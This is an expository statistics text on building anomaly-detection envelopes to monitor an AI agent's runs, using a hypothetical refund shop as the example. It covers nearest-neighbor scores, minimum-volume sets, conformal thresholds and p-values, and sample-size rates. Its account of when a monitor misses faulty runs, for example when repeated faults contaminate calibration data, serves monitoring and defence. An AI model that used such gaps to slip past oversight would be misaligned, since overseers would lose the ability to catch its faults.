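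The main setting is K, and a poor choice can flag whole groups of normal runs or hide faults. Suppose K is 20 and the log contains only 12 bulk returns. The twentieth neighbor of any bulk return is an ordinary small refund far away, so every bulk return looks abnormal. If the agent has already made the same mistake 20 times in the training log, though, the next occurrence has 20 close neighbors and looks normal. The method also has to keep all the runs and search them whenever a new one arrives. To save time, Root and colleagues train a simpler model to approximate the scores.

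Gu and colleagues tested nearest-neighbor scores on more than 20,000 synthetic datasets. A method failed on a dataset if it did not rank anomalies significantly better than chance. The average-distance score failed on 56% of the datasets. In the earlier study that created the collection, the one-class SVM failed on 72%, and the best method, which isolates points with random splits, failed on 55%. These tests did not involve AI agents, and the training data contained anomalies, so the percentages may not apply to a log of vetted runs.

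A single distance threshold can also fit poorly when some kinds of normal run are much rarer than others. A normal run in a sparse group may be farther from its neighbors than a faulty run just outside a dense group. The local outlier factor, another method in the comparison, addresses this by comparing a run's isolation with that of its neighbors. On speech data with 617 features, it ranked a random anomaly above a random normal point 73% of the time, compared with 68% for the average-distance score. On cancer data with 30 features, it did so 81% of the time, compared with 98% for the average-distance score. Because the local outlier factor measures relative density, its envelope does not approximate the smallest region.

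### A rule with a guarantee for finite logs

The convergence results above apply as a log grows without limit, so the shop can't use them to judge how good its envelope is after 4,000 runs. Scott and Nowak proved the first explicit finite-sample bounds for minimum-volume sets.

Their rule starts from a list of candidate regions, fixed before anyone looks at the training runs. For example, the shop could choose 16 possible ranges for each of its five features. Combining them gives 16⁵ boxes, or about a million. Let P̂(C) be the observed coverage of a candidate C, meaning the share of training runs inside it, and let φ be a tolerance. The rule is:

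choose the candidate with the smallest µ(C) among those with P̂(C) ≥ 1 − α − φ

The tolerance must be large enough that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the observed coverage of every candidate is within φ of its true coverage. Statisticians call this uniform convergence, because one bound holds for all candidates at once. Scott and Nowak's theorem is that the chosen region Ĉ then satisfies both of the following with probability at least 1 − δ:

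- µ(Ĉ) is no larger than the size of the smallest candidate whose true coverage is at least 1 − α
- P(Ĉ) ≥ 1 − α − 2φ

The theorem requires independent runs from the same distribution P, but it makes no assumption about what P looks like.

To prove this, suppose every observed coverage is within φ of the true coverage, and let C₀ be the smallest candidate whose true coverage is at least 1 − α. The observed coverage of C₀ is then at least 1 − α − φ, so C₀ is eligible for selection. The selected region is the smallest eligible candidate, so it is no larger than C₀. Its observed coverage is also at least 1 − α − φ, so its true coverage is at least 1 − α − 2φ.

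If a bound on the error in observed coverage holds for all candidates at once with high probability, it also holds for whichever one the rule picks. A separate high-probability bound for each candidate wouldn't be enough, because the rule uses the same runs to choose a region and to measure its coverage. It picks the smallest region that passes, which favors candidates whose observed coverage is higher than their true coverage by chance. Among a million candidates, a few are likely to have observed coverage well above their true coverage.

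For a list of N candidates, Scott and Nowak use the tolerance

φ = √((ln N + ln(2/δ)) / 2n)

The formula comes from a standard bound on how far an observed frequency is likely to be from the true probability. For one candidate, the chance of an error larger than φ is at most 2exp(−2nφ²). Multiplying by N bounds the chance that any candidate has such an error, and setting the result equal to δ gives the formula. Since N appears only inside a logarithm, the required number of runs grows slowly with the length of the list. With δ = 0.05, a tolerance of 0.01 requires about 18,000 runs for a single candidate and about 88,000 for a million.

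The refund shop has far fewer runs. With n = 4,000 and a million boxes, the tolerance is 4.7 percentage points. If the target is 95%, the rule picks the smallest box that contains at least 90.3% of the training runs, and the theorem guarantees only that the box covers at least 85.6% of normal runs. At 2,000 normal runs a day, the shop could get almost 290 false alarms a day instead of the 100 it planned for.

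In this form, the rule puts the whole error into coverage and none into size. Scott and Nowak therefore let the operator demand more observed coverage in exchange for a weaker guarantee about size. For the refund shop, three versions compare as follows:

| Observed coverage required | Guaranteed coverage | No larger than the best box with coverage of |
|---|---|---|
| 90.3% | 85.6% | 95% |
| 95% | 90.3% | 99.7% |
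| 99.7% | 95% | 104% (no such box) |

The last version guarantees the coverage the shop wanted but gives no useful guarantee about the region's size. The middle version, which Polonik studied, requires no tolerance when choosing the region. In Scott and Nowak's simulations with a two-dimensional bell curve, it had a lower total error than the original rule.

### Infinitely many candidates

Many natural families of regions, such as the family of all balls, are infinite, so ln N is infinite and the formula for φ is useless. However, balls can pick out only a limited number of different subsets of the logged runs. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures how rich a family is in the subsets it can pick out. It is the largest number of points that can be arranged so that, for every subset of them, some region in the family contains that subset and none of the other points.

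Intervals on a line have a VC dimension of 2 because an interval can contain neither, either one, or both of two given points, but it can't contain the outer two of three points without the middle one. Balls in d dimensions have a VC dimension of d + 1, which is 3 for disks in a plane and 21 for balls in 20 dimensions.

A family with VC dimension V can pick out at most about nⱽ different subsets of n runs, far fewer than the 2ⁿ subsets that exist. This is why V ln n can take the place of ln N. Scott and Nowak's tolerance for such a family is

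φ = √(32(V ln n + ln(8/δ)) / n)

For balls in 20 dimensions and δ = 0.05, a tolerance of 1 percentage point requires about 127 million runs, which the shop would need 174 years to collect at 2,000 a day. With 4,000 runs, the tolerance is about 120 percentage points, too large to guarantee any coverage. For a 95% target, the guaranteed coverage rises above zero only when the log has about 32,000 runs.

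Coverage can fall short by twice the tolerance, so limiting the whole shortfall to one percentage point requires a tolerance of 0.005. That takes about 350,000 runs for a million candidates and 550 million for the balls. The sample-size inequalities in Scott and Nowak's published paper give the same numbers for a tolerance of 0.01, about four times as many runs as the paper's formulas for φ require. This is probably because Scott and Nowak kept constants from their 2005 report, in which the corresponding quantity was the whole shortfall.

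A small family has a low tolerance but may not contain a good region. If normal runs form two separate groups, the best single ball also covers the empty space between them, and the theorem guarantees only a region as small as that ball. A family flexible enough to approximate every region has an infinite VC dimension, which makes the bound useless. Scott and Nowak therefore let the family grow with the log. For a grid over the features, where each cell is either in or out, the number of cells must increase without limit but more slowly than the number of runs. They give a second rule that chooses the fineness of the grid by minimizing µ(C) + 2φ(C), so a finer grid is chosen only if it reduces the size µ(C) by more than it increases the penalty 2φ(C).

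### How loose are these bounds?

The numbers above are sufficient for the guarantee but usually much larger than necessary. The formula for a finite list allows for the variability of a region with 50% coverage, where observed frequencies fluctuate most. Frequencies near 95% fluctuate much less, so a sharper version of the bound would reduce the shop's tolerance from 4.7 percentage points to about 2 for boxes with coverage near 95%. The formula also treats errors in the million boxes as separate, although many boxes overlap almost completely and tend to be wrong together. The VC bound also has loose constants and must hold for the worst possible distribution.

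Scott and Nowak had this problem when they tested regions built from decision trees. One of their theoretically justified penalties was too large to give meaningful results, so they multiplied it by 0.01. Penalties of this kind shrink roughly with the square root of the number of runs, so this scaling is like assuming 10,000 times as much data. They call the choice of factor "somewhat arbitrary". Another penalty needed no such adjustment, and with 10,000 points from a mixture of two bell curves, it produced a region almost identical to the true one.

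The theory is more useful for showing what drives the error than for predicting it. Much of the data is required because the same runs are used both to choose among many regions and to measure their coverage. Once the shop has fixed a score, it only has to choose the threshold. The resulting regions are nested, so their VC dimension is 1, and the shop can measure their coverage with the 1,000 calibration runs however complicated the score is.

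## How can the false-alarm rate be guaranteed?

The refund shop has fitted a score on 4,000 training runs and set aside 1,000 calibration runs. If it uses those 1,000 only to choose the threshold, it can guarantee a false-alarm rate without knowing the distribution of normal runs, however complicated the score is and however many features it uses. This method, called split conformal prediction, assumes only that the calibration runs and the new run are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them doesn't change their joint distribution. Independent runs from the same distribution are exchangeable, but an update to the agent or a new line of products can break the assumption.

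### Choosing the threshold

Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, present the method as a way to predict an unknown value from known features. An envelope has no such value to predict, so the steps are simpler:

1. Fit a score on the training runs, with higher values for more unusual runs, and then leave it unchanged.
2. Compute the score of each of the m calibration runs.
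3. Sort these scores from smallest to largest and take the kth as the threshold, where k is (1 − α)(m + 1), rounded up.
4. Raise an alarm if a new run scores above the threshold.

With 1,000 calibration runs and a target of α = 1%, (1 − α)(m + 1) is 990.99, so the threshold is the 991st smallest score, and nine calibration runs have scores above it.

The guarantee follows from ranking the new run by score together with the 1,000 calibration runs. If no two scores are equal, the new run is equally likely to have any of the 1,001 ranks, because the runs are exchangeable and the score was fixed beforehand. It triggers an alarm only if it scores higher than at least 991 calibration runs, and so has one of the ten ranks from 992 to 1,001. The probability of a false alarm is therefore 10/1,001, or 0.999%. In general, it is (m + 1 − k)/(m + 1), which is at most α because k is at least (1 − α)(m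 + 1).

The formula uses m + 1 because the new run is ranked together with the m calibration runs. Leaving exactly ten of the 1,000 calibration runs above the threshold would give a false-alarm rate of 1.1%, because 11 of the new run's 1,001 possible ranks would trigger an alarm. A 1% target requires at least 99 calibration runs. With fewer, k is larger than m, and the only threshold that keeps the guarantee is infinity, which never triggers an alarm.

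Ties between scores can only lower the false-alarm rate, sometimes to almost zero. Suppose the score is the number of tool calls, no normal run makes more than six, and 3% make exactly six. The threshold is then six, so normal runs never trigger an alarm, but neither do faulty runs with six calls or fewer. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without ties, the rate is also at least α − 1/(m + 1), so the shop's rate is between 0.9% and 1%.

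The guarantee holds only if the shop chooses the score without using the calibration runs. If it fits both a one-class SVM and a nearest-neighbor score and keeps whichever does better on the calibration runs, its choice favors those runs over new ones, and the guarantee no longer holds. The training runs, however, could come from an older version of the agent or contain many faults. That might make the score worse at detection but wouldn't affect the false-alarm rate.

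Faulty calibration runs are a bigger problem. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 runs contain the same unnoticed fault and have the 20 highest scores. The threshold is the tenth-highest score, so it falls in the middle of this group. Normal runs then trigger almost no alarms, but a new run with the same fault triggers one slightly less than half the time.

### Wilks's tolerance regions

This use of ranks dates back to at least 1941. *Wilks tolerance limit sample sizes* summarizes an equation that the statistician Samuel Wilks gave that year. It calculates how large a sample must be for the range between its smallest and largest values to contain a desired proportion of a continuous population with a specified probability. Statisticians call such a range a tolerance region.

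A sample of n values divides the number line into n + 1 gaps, and each gap contains 1/(n + 1) of the population on average. The range from the smallest value to the largest leaves out the two outermost gaps. If the shop looks only at refund amounts, 473 logged refunds are enough for 95% confidence that this range covers at least 99% of normal amounts.

Runs with five features have no natural order from smallest to largest, but they can be ordered by a single score. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, shows that split conformal prediction amounts to applying Wilks's method to these scores. Once the score is fixed, the method keeps every run whose score is at most the kth smallest. Vovk also points out that classical statistics has two kinds of tolerance region. One has the stated coverage on average over samples, and the other has at least the stated coverage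 with a chosen level of confidence.

### The calibration sample in hand

The 1% bound holds on average over all the calibration samples the shop might have drawn. The shop has only one sample, and it may keep the resulting threshold for months. If that sample happened to contain few unusual runs, the threshold is too low, and the shop gets too many false alarms until it recalibrates.

If the runs are independent and the score is continuous, the distribution of the true false-alarm rate is known exactly. Coverage has a Beta distribution with parameters k and m + 1 − k, which is Beta(991, 10) for the shop. The shop's coverage averages 99%, and its false-alarm rate has a standard deviation of 0.31 percentage points. The true rate exceeds 1% in about 46% of calibrations and exceeds 1.57% in one out of 20. At 2,000 normal runs a day, the shop expects 20 false alarms a day on average, but it has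 a one-in-20 chance of a calibration that gives 31 or more and the same chance of one that gives 11 or fewer.

One can also check the 1.57% figure with the binomial distribution instead of the Beta distribution. The threshold is the tenth-highest calibration score, so the true false-alarm rate exceeds 1.57% only if at most nine of the 1,000 calibration runs fall among the most unusual 1.57% of normal runs. The expected number is 15.7, and the chance of nine or fewer is 5%.

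Vovk proves this binomial condition and gives a simpler bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true false-alarm rate is at most α + √(ln(1/δ)/2m). For the shop, with δ = 0.05, this bound is 4.9%, three times the exact figure. Like the bound for a finite list of regions, it allows for as much variability as a region with 50% coverage would have, so it is very loose for small false-alarm rates.

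An operator who wants more than an average can choose a higher threshold. With 1,000 calibration runs, the 996th smallest score gives 97% confidence that the true rate is at most 1%, while the 995th gives only 93%. The cost is some detection power, because the average false-alarm rate falls to 0.5%. This cost shrinks as the calibration sample grows:

| Calibration runs | Threshold for a 1% average | Rate exceeded in one calibration out of 20 | Average rate needed for 95% confidence of at most 1% |
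|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | largest score | 2.98% | not possible |
| 1,000 | 991st smallest | 1.57% | 0.50% |
| 10,000 | 9,901st smallest | 1.17% | 0.84% |
| 100,000 | 99,001st smallest | 1.05% | 0.95% |

The spread depends mainly on how many calibration runs lie near or beyond the threshold. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2022) note in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that the relative spread of the false-alarm rate is roughly proportional to 1/√(mα). For the shop, mα is 10, so the relative spread is about 31%. With a 10% target, the same 1,000 runs would give a relative spread of about 9%.

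At least 299 runs are needed for 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is at most 1%, with the threshold set at the largest score. With fewer runs, there is more than a 5% chance that none of them falls among the most unusual 1%. In *How Many Categories Are Enough?*, Thai and Nguyen (2026) do the same calculation for systems that inspect factory products for defects and get 59 categories for a 5% rate. They count product categories instead of images because the threshold has to work for new categories, and more images of one category add no independent evidence about others. They had only three or four categories available for this step, so they couldn't certify any threshold. Similarly, 50 runs in which one customer repeats the same complaint shouldn't count as 50 independent runs.

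Exchangeability alone is enough to guarantee the false-alarm rate on average over calibration samples, but not for the particular sample an auditor has. Suppose an auditor has an archive of 1,001 runs, picks 1,000 at random for calibration and treats the remaining run as new. All 1,001 runs are exchangeable, so the average guarantee holds. But knowing which 1,000 were picked also identifies the remaining run, so the probability of an alarm given that calibration sample is either 0 or 1.

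A related method, full conformal prediction, uses the whole log both to fit the score and to set the threshold. It also includes the new run when fitting the score, so that the new run is treated the same way as the logged ones. An envelope would therefore need a new fit for every run. The method has the same average guarantee, but Angelopoulos and colleagues construct a score for which coverage is zero on a share of samples close to α. The score is contrived, and they expect that many ordinary scores behave better. The split method rules out this failure for every score when runs are independent, and it requires far less computation.

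### Conformal p-values

A threshold reduces each run to alarm or no alarm. A conformal p-value keeps more information:

p = (1 + number of calibration runs that score at least as high as the new run) / (m + 1)

If three of the shop's 1,000 calibration runs score at least as high as a new run, its p-value is 4/1,001, or about 0.004. For a normal run, the probability that p is at most α is no more than α. Raising an alarm when p ≤ 0.01 is the same rule as using the 991st smallest calibration score as the threshold. The chance that a run is normal also depends on how common faults are and what they look like, so a p-value of 0.004 doesn't mean that this chance is 0.4%.

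No conformal p-value can be lower than 1/(m + 1), which is about 0.001 for the shop. A $5,000 refund and a $5 million refund get the same p-value if both score above every calibration run. Very small samples make ordinary false-alarm targets impossible. Thai and Nguyen study inspection systems that get between one and eight normal images of each product. With four images, no p-value can be below 0.2.

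### Testing many runs at once

The limit also matters when an operator tests many runs. Suppose the shop wants at most a 5% chance of any false alarm in a day with 2,000 normal runs. The simplest approach, the Bonferroni correction, divides 5% by 2,000 and raises an alarm only when p is at most 0.000025. A p-value that low requires at least 39,999 calibration runs.

Most teams would tolerate some false alarms if enough of the alarms were real. At a 1% false-alarm rate, 2,000 normal runs produce about 20 false alarms, so if the envelope also catches five faulty runs, about 80% of the alarms are false. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false alarms among all alarms, counting days without alarms as zero. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is the standard way to control it. For N runs and a target rate q, the procedure sorts the p-values and finds the largest r for which the rth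 smallest is at most rq/N. It then flags the r runs with the smallest p-values.

Conformal p-values from the same calibration sample are not independent, because if the calibration scores happen to be low, every new run looks more unusual. Bates and colleagues prove that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure tolerates this dependence. If the score is continuous and the normal runs are independent of each other and of the log, the false discovery rate is at most q times the share of normal runs in the batch. They prove a similar result for a version that estimates this share and adjusts for it, which helps mainly when many runs are abnormal. Both results hold on average over calibration samples.

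The lower limit on p-values can still make the procedure useless. With 2,000 runs and a target of 10%, the smallest possible p-value meets the condition only if r is at least 20. The shop therefore gets either no alarms or at least 20 each day, so five faulty runs would usually go unflagged even if they all scored above every calibration run. To be able to flag just one run, the shop would need 19,999 calibration runs.

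Other procedures fail because of the dependence. Fisher's combination test adds the logarithms of all the p-values to test whether a batch contains any abnormal runs. Bates and colleagues show that any two conformal p-values of normal runs have a correlation of 1/(m + 2). This is only about 0.001 for the shop, but over 2,000 runs it roughly triples the variance of the sum. Their large-sample formula implies that a test meant to raise a false alarm on 5% of normal days would do so on about 17%. For the worst 10% of calibration samples, the rate would be at least 57%. They also derive a correction that restores the 5% rate on average.

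"Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values" also offers a more general fix, calibration-conditional p-values. The method raises each p-value just enough that, with a confidence chosen in advance, the p-values are valid for the calibration sample in hand at every threshold at once. An operator can then look at the scores before setting the threshold. Once the calibration sample is fixed, the p-values of different runs are also independent, so Fisher's test and other standard procedures are valid with the chosen confidence.

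This fix reduces detection power. With 1,000 calibration runs and 90% confidence, one version raises a p-value from 0.025 to 0.038 and the smallest possible p-value from 0.001 to 0.0046. An alarm at 1% then requires that at most three calibration runs score as high as the new run, so the average false-alarm rate is 0.4%. If the operator had chosen the 1% threshold in advance, the average could have been 0.6% with the same confidence. The better-known Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart inequality adds the same amount to every p-value. It would raise the smallest to about 0.04, so the operator could never raise an alarm at 1%.

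### Why a useless score still has the guarantee

The proof of the 1% bound uses only the ranks of the scores, so it applies to any score fixed in advance, even the last digits of a run's duration. *On Volume Minimization in Conformal Regression* gives a simpler example, a method that returns the set of all possible values with probability 1 − α and the empty set otherwise. This method has coverage of exactly 1 − α without using any data.

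The guarantee therefore doesn't help the shop choose between scores. Theory suggests aiming for the score 1/f(x), where f is the density of normal runs, because it gives the smallest envelopes on average. Tibshirani and colleagues explain why by treating the problem as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the calibration runs and the new run are exchangeable, and the envelope contains every possible new run for which the test would not reject it. They also recover the known result that any method must be a conformal method with some score if it ignores the order of past runs and has the stated coverage for all exchangeable data. An operator who wants this guarantee therefore only needs to consider conformal methods.

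An envelope's size corresponds to an error rate. If a new run were drawn uniformly from all possible runs, as measured by µ, its chance of landing inside the envelope would be proportional to the envelope's size. The envelope with the smallest average size therefore gives the test that most often rejects such a run.

Suppose someone shows the shop all 1,001 runs without revealing which is new. If the new run is normal, each of the 1,001 is equally likely to be the new one. If the new run is drawn from a uniform distribution and the others are normal, the probability that a particular run x is the new one is proportional to the product of the other 1,000 runs' densities. That is the product of all 1,001 densities divided by f(x), so the probability is proportional to 1/f(x). By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the most powerful test flags the new run when its f(x) is among the lowest, breaking ties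 at random to make the false-alarm rate exact.

This result holds for any number of calibration runs, whereas much of the earlier work on the best score assumed unlimited data. Tibshirani and colleagues credit two other recent papers with closely related results and present theirs mainly as a simpler derivation. The result has the same limitation as minimum-volume sets, which is that evenly spread runs are a poor model of most agent failures. It also uses the true density f, so a score based on a poor estimate may give a much larger envelope.

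### Far fewer runs than learning the shape

Under Scott and Nowak's bounds, keeping the shortfall in coverage within one percentage point takes about 350,000 runs, even when the region is chosen from a finite list of a million boxes. With a fixed score and a 95% coverage target, about 1,400 calibration runs achieve the same accuracy with 95% confidence, in any number of dimensions. Part of the gap arises because the larger number comes from a loose bound that also limits the size of the region. But most of it arises because calibration chooses among nested regions that differ only in their threshold.

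Calibration controls the region's size to some extent. *On Volume Minimization in Conformal Regression* shows that calibration picks the smallest region the fixed score can produce with observed coverage slightly above the target. With 1,000 independent calibration runs and a 95% target, the paper's bound on size gives 95% confidence that the region is no larger than the one the same score would need for 99.4% coverage. With a 99% target, the same formula would require more than 100% coverage, so the bound is no use to the shop.

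These comparisons are only with other regions from the same score. The paper's analysis supports using more of the data to learn the score than to calibrate it, much like the shop's split of 4,000 and 1,000. If the score learned from those 4,000 runs poorly captures normal behavior, calibration can only raise the threshold until the envelope covers 99% of normal runs, and the larger envelope may then include many of the faulty runs the shop wants to catch.

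## How many runs are needed when behavior has many dimensions?

Calibration with about 1,000 runs gives an envelope the right coverage, whether a run has 2 features or 2,000. But it doesn't bring the envelope close to the smallest possible size, and the number of runs needed for that can grow exponentially with the number of features.

### Right coverage, wrong size

The difference is clear in a simulation by Lei, Robins and Wasserman (2011), in *Efficient Nonparametric Conformal Prediction Regions*. They drew points with two features from a mixture of two bell curves, aimed for 90% coverage, and combined a kernel density estimate with full conformal prediction. The smallest region with 90% coverage has an area of 28.0. Over 1,000 repetitions, their regions averaged:

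| Logged points | Coverage | Area | Excess area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 89.7% | 34.3 | 6.3 |
| 1,000 | 90.0% | 31.1 | 3.1 |

Coverage was almost exact even with 200 points, but the region was 22% too large. Five times as much data halved the excess.

Excess volume reduces detection power because abnormal runs can land in the extra space. If abnormal runs are spread evenly over an area ten times as large as the smallest region, the ideal envelope misses 10% of them and the envelope from 200 points misses about 12%. This loss is small, but the same error in width creates more excess volume when there are more features. A region 10% too wide in every direction has 1.2 times the ideal volume with 2 features, 6.7 times with 20 and almost 14,000 times with 100.

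### How quickly the region improves

Rigollet and Vert worked out how fast a thresholded kernel density estimate approaches the true density level set. This rate depends on the number of features d and on two properties of the density f near the level λ.

The first property is the density's smoothness, β. Around any point x₀ where the density is close to λ, a polynomial of degree below β must match the density to within L‖x − x₀‖^β, for some constant L. With β = 1, this limits how steep the density can be, and with β = 2, it also limits how abruptly the slope can change. Where the density is far from λ, almost any small amount of smoothness is enough.

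The second property, γ, describes how steeply the density crosses the level λ. For small ε, the points where the density is within ε of λ but not equal to it must have a total size of at most cε^γ, for some constant c. On the side of a bell curve, where the density crosses λ with a nonzero slope, γ = 1. If a density with one feature has a smooth peak of height exactly λ, the density is close to λ at many more points, and γ is only 1/2.

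The rates follow from a short calculation. A kernel estimate with bandwidth h averages over a neighborhood of width h, which causes a systematic error of order h^β. About nhᵈ runs fall in that neighborhood, so the random error is of order 1/√(nhᵈ). The two errors balance when h is about n^(−1/(2β+d)), and the total error is then about

φ = n^(−β/(2β+d))

The estimate usually puts a point on the wrong side of the level only if the true density there is within about φ of λ. By the second condition, such points have a total size of about φ^γ, and each adds at most about φ to the excess-mass error, the integral of |f − λ| over the places where the two regions disagree. This gives two rates:

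- the symmetric difference, the total size of those places, shrinks as φ^γ = n^(−γβ/(2β+d))
- the excess-mass error shrinks as φ^(1+γ) = n^(−(1+γ)β/(2β+d))

In the exact theorem, the first rate has n/ln n instead of n and requires a slightly raised threshold. Both rates assume that γ times the smaller of β and 1 is at most 1. If this product is greater than 1, either the region or everything outside it has an empty interior.

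The excess-mass error matters more for detecting evenly spread faults, because it determines the extra volume of an envelope with the right coverage.

When the operator specifies coverage instead of the threshold λ, Lei and colleagues prove the same rate for the symmetric difference, plus an error of order √(ln n/n) from estimating λ. This extra error shrinks at the same speed regardless of the number of dimensions.

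Their simulation roughly fits the excess-mass rate, which is n^(−1/2) when β = γ = 1 and there are two features. At that rate, five times as many points should divide the excess by 2.2, and the observed factor was 2.0. Their own theorem concerns the symmetric difference. Its exponent is 1/4, and it predicts a factor of only 1.4. They used an exponent of 1/2 to predict a factor of 1.9, which they present as support for the theorem.

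### Why no method can do much better

No method can beat these rates for every density that meets the two conditions. To prove this, Rigollet and Vert start with runs spread evenly over a cube and cut each feature's range into q pieces, which gives qᵈ cells. In some cells, they add a small bump or dent to the density. The smoothness condition limits the height of a bump of width 1/q to about q^(−β).

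If λ is the density of the even spread, the level set contains the bumps and leaves out the dents. When q is about n^(1/(2β+d)), the bumps are so low that no method can reliably tell a bump from a dent using n runs, so every method gets a constant share of these cells wrong. The condition on γ allows about q^(d−γβ) such cells, with a total size of about q^(−γβ). This matches the upper bound on the symmetric difference apart from the logarithm. Multiplying this total size by the height of a bump gives the rate for excess mass.

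This lower bound requires γβ ≤ 1, which excludes the common case of a density with smoothness 2 that crosses the level at a nonzero slope. Lei and colleagues object that the construction works only for levels close to 1, so it gives little information about the coverage targets people use.

Ohn largely fills both gaps by proving a lower bound on the excess-mass error for γ = 1 and any β ≥ 1. The proof perturbs a truncated bell curve, and coverage determines the level. The theorem applies to regions that may depend on facts known in advance, such as a customer's request, and those facts count toward d.

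### What the rates imply for a log

With β = 2 and γ = 1, the excess-mass error shrinks as n^(−4/(4+d)), so halving it takes 2^(1+d/4) times as many runs. The table omits logarithmic factors. Its last row is for 768 features, a common length for text embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning).

| Features | Runs to halve the excess-mass error | Runs to halve the symmetric difference | Fall in excess-mass error when the log doubles |
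|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.8 times as many | 8 times | 37% |
| 5 | 4.8 times | 23 times | 27% |
| 20 | 64 times | 4,096 times | 11% |
| 100 | 67 million times | 4.5 × 10¹⁵ times | 2.6% |
| 768 | 10⁵⁸ times | 10¹¹⁶ times | 0.4% |

The refund shop has 4,000 training runs and gets 2,000 new ones a day. Halving the excess-mass error would take about a week with the shop's five features, four months with 20, and about 370,000 years with 100.

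The problem is that most of a high-dimensional feature space contains no runs. If the shop splits the range of each of 20 features in half, it gets 1,048,576 cells, and its 4,000 runs leave at least 99.6% of them empty. A kernel estimate therefore needs wide neighborhoods to include any runs. With 20 features and β = 2, a thousand times as many runs reduces the best neighborhood width, or bandwidth, by only 25%.

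These figures describe how fast the error falls, not how large it is. The unstated constants depend on the number of features, and the lower bounds concern the hardest densities that meet the conditions, so the density behind a real log may be much easier to estimate. Greater smoothness makes the error fall faster. If β equaled d, halving the excess-mass error would take 2.8 times as many runs in any dimension. But an operator can't confirm that much smoothness from a log, and a kernel that exploits it must take negative values in places.

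Ohn explains that once calibration has fixed the coverage, extra volume comes only from points that the density estimate ranks in the wrong order across the boundary. If the estimate's largest error near the boundary is r, the extra volume at a given coverage is at most of order r², up to a possible logarithmic factor. If r is instead the root-mean-square error, the guaranteed bound is only of order r^(4/3), which is larger when r is small. A density model with a low average error can therefore still produce a poorly shaped envelope.

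### Restricting the shape

Some assumption is unavoidable, even with one feature. In *Computing High-dimensional Confidence Sets for Arbitrary Distributions*, Gao, Shan and colleagues (2025) call finding the smallest region "statistically intractable" in full generality. For example, suppose the range of possible run durations is divided into a million tiny intervals, and normal runs are spread evenly over 10,000 of them, picked at random. The smallest region with 99% coverage then consists of 9,900 of those 10,000 intervals.

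After 4,000 runs, the shop has seen about 3,300 of the 10,000 intervals and knows nothing about where the others are. To reach 99% coverage, it must include almost all of the million intervals in the grid, which makes its envelope about 100 times too large. However many runs the shop logs, a fine enough grid would cause the same problem. The smoothness condition rules out such densities. Instead of assuming smoothness, an operator can restrict the shape of the region.

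Berthet and Einmahl study the second option. They assume that the true level set belongs to a suitable family of convex sets, such as the ellipsoids, and that the density crosses the level at a definite slope. The best-fitting members of the family then approach the true set at the rate n^(−1/3), whatever the number of features, so halving the distance to the true boundary takes 8 times as many runs. The excess-mass error is roughly proportional to the square of this distance, so halving the error takes about 2.8 times as many runs, the same as for the kernel estimate with two features. The number of features can still affect the constants.

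The result fails if the true region isn't in the family, for example because normal runs form two separate groups, and collecting more runs won't correct this. As with the VC bounds, a richer family reduces this error but requires more runs.

### Assuming a low-dimensional surface

The number of runs needed may depend on a dimension lower than the number of features. If a log records every refund in both dollars and euros at a fixed exchange rate, the euro amount adds a feature but no information, so the runs lie on a flat surface with one dimension fewer. More generally, runs with D features may lie on a curved surface, called a manifold, whose smaller dimension d is the intrinsic dimension of the data.

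Jiang (2017), in *Density Level Set Estimation on Manifolds with DBSCAN*, proved the first rates for level sets in this setting. DBSCAN is a popular clustering method that picks out points with at least k logged points within a distance ε and groups those that are close together. Picking out these points amounts to putting a threshold on a nearest-neighbor score. Jiang measures error by the Hausdorff distance, the farthest that any point of either region lies from the other region. If the density drops below λ in proportion to the sth power of the distance from the true region, the error shrinks, up to logarithms, as

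- n^(−1/(2s+D)) when runs fill the whole feature space
- n^(−1/(2s+d·max(1,s))) when they lie on a d-dimensional surface

With s = 1 and 100 features, halving this error takes about 5 × 10³⁰ times as many runs in the first case, but only 128 times as many if the runs lie on a five-dimensional surface. The surface requires fewer runs because the number within a small distance r of a point grows as rᵈ, which makes nearby runs much easier to find.

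*Density estimation on an unknown submanifold* gives a convergence rate for estimating the density itself that also depends on the surface's dimension d and not on the dimension D of the surrounding space. The rate depends on the smoothness of the density or the surface, whichever is lower. *Level set and density estimation on manifolds* (2020) proves that estimated level sets on a manifold converge in both Hausdorff distance and size, as long as the density has no plateau at the chosen level.

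Jiang's result has demanding conditions. The surface must be smooth and bounded, have no edges, curve only moderately and not come too close to itself. The reference measure also changes from volume in the full space to area on the surface, because every region on the surface has zero volume, so all of them would count as equally small by volume.

Someone also has to find d. Jiang uses an estimate that compares the distance r_k(x) from a point to its kth nearest neighbor with the distance to its 2kth:

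d̂(x) = ln 2 / ln(r_2k(x)/r_k(x))

If the 40th neighbor is 15% farther away than the 20th, the estimated dimension d is about 5. On a 100-dimensional surface, the gap would be only 0.7%, so small random variations in distance could change the estimate a lot. In principle, d is easy to learn. *Minimax Rates for Estimating the Dimension of a Manifold* (Kim, Rinaldo and Wasserman, 2016) shows that for well-behaved surfaces, the best method's chance of choosing the wrong dimension falls faster than exponentially as the number of runs grows.

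Noise is a bigger problem, because if random variation pushes runs off the surface in every direction, they fill the whole feature space again. *Estimation of Riemannian Quantities from Noisy Data via Density Derivatives* (2026) studies this case for Gaussian noise, and the rates for its kernel-based estimates depend on D. It suggests that using the surface more directly might avoid that dependence. Noise much smaller than the distance between neighboring runs probably does little harm, but whether an agent's runs lie that close to any low-dimensional surface is an empirical question.

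### Finding the best ball

Restricting the envelope's shape reduces the number of runs required, but fitting the envelope can still be computationally hard. Finding the smallest ball that contains, say, 95% of a set of points is NP-hard, even though a ball is about the simplest region there is. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can solve every case in time polynomial in the size of the input.

A simple but crude way to approximate the best ball is to try every logged run as a center. If the best ball has radius R, any logged run inside it is at most 2R from everything else inside it, so a ball of radius 2R around that run covers the best ball. The search therefore finds a ball with at most twice the best radius, but in d dimensions this can mean 2ᵈ times the volume.

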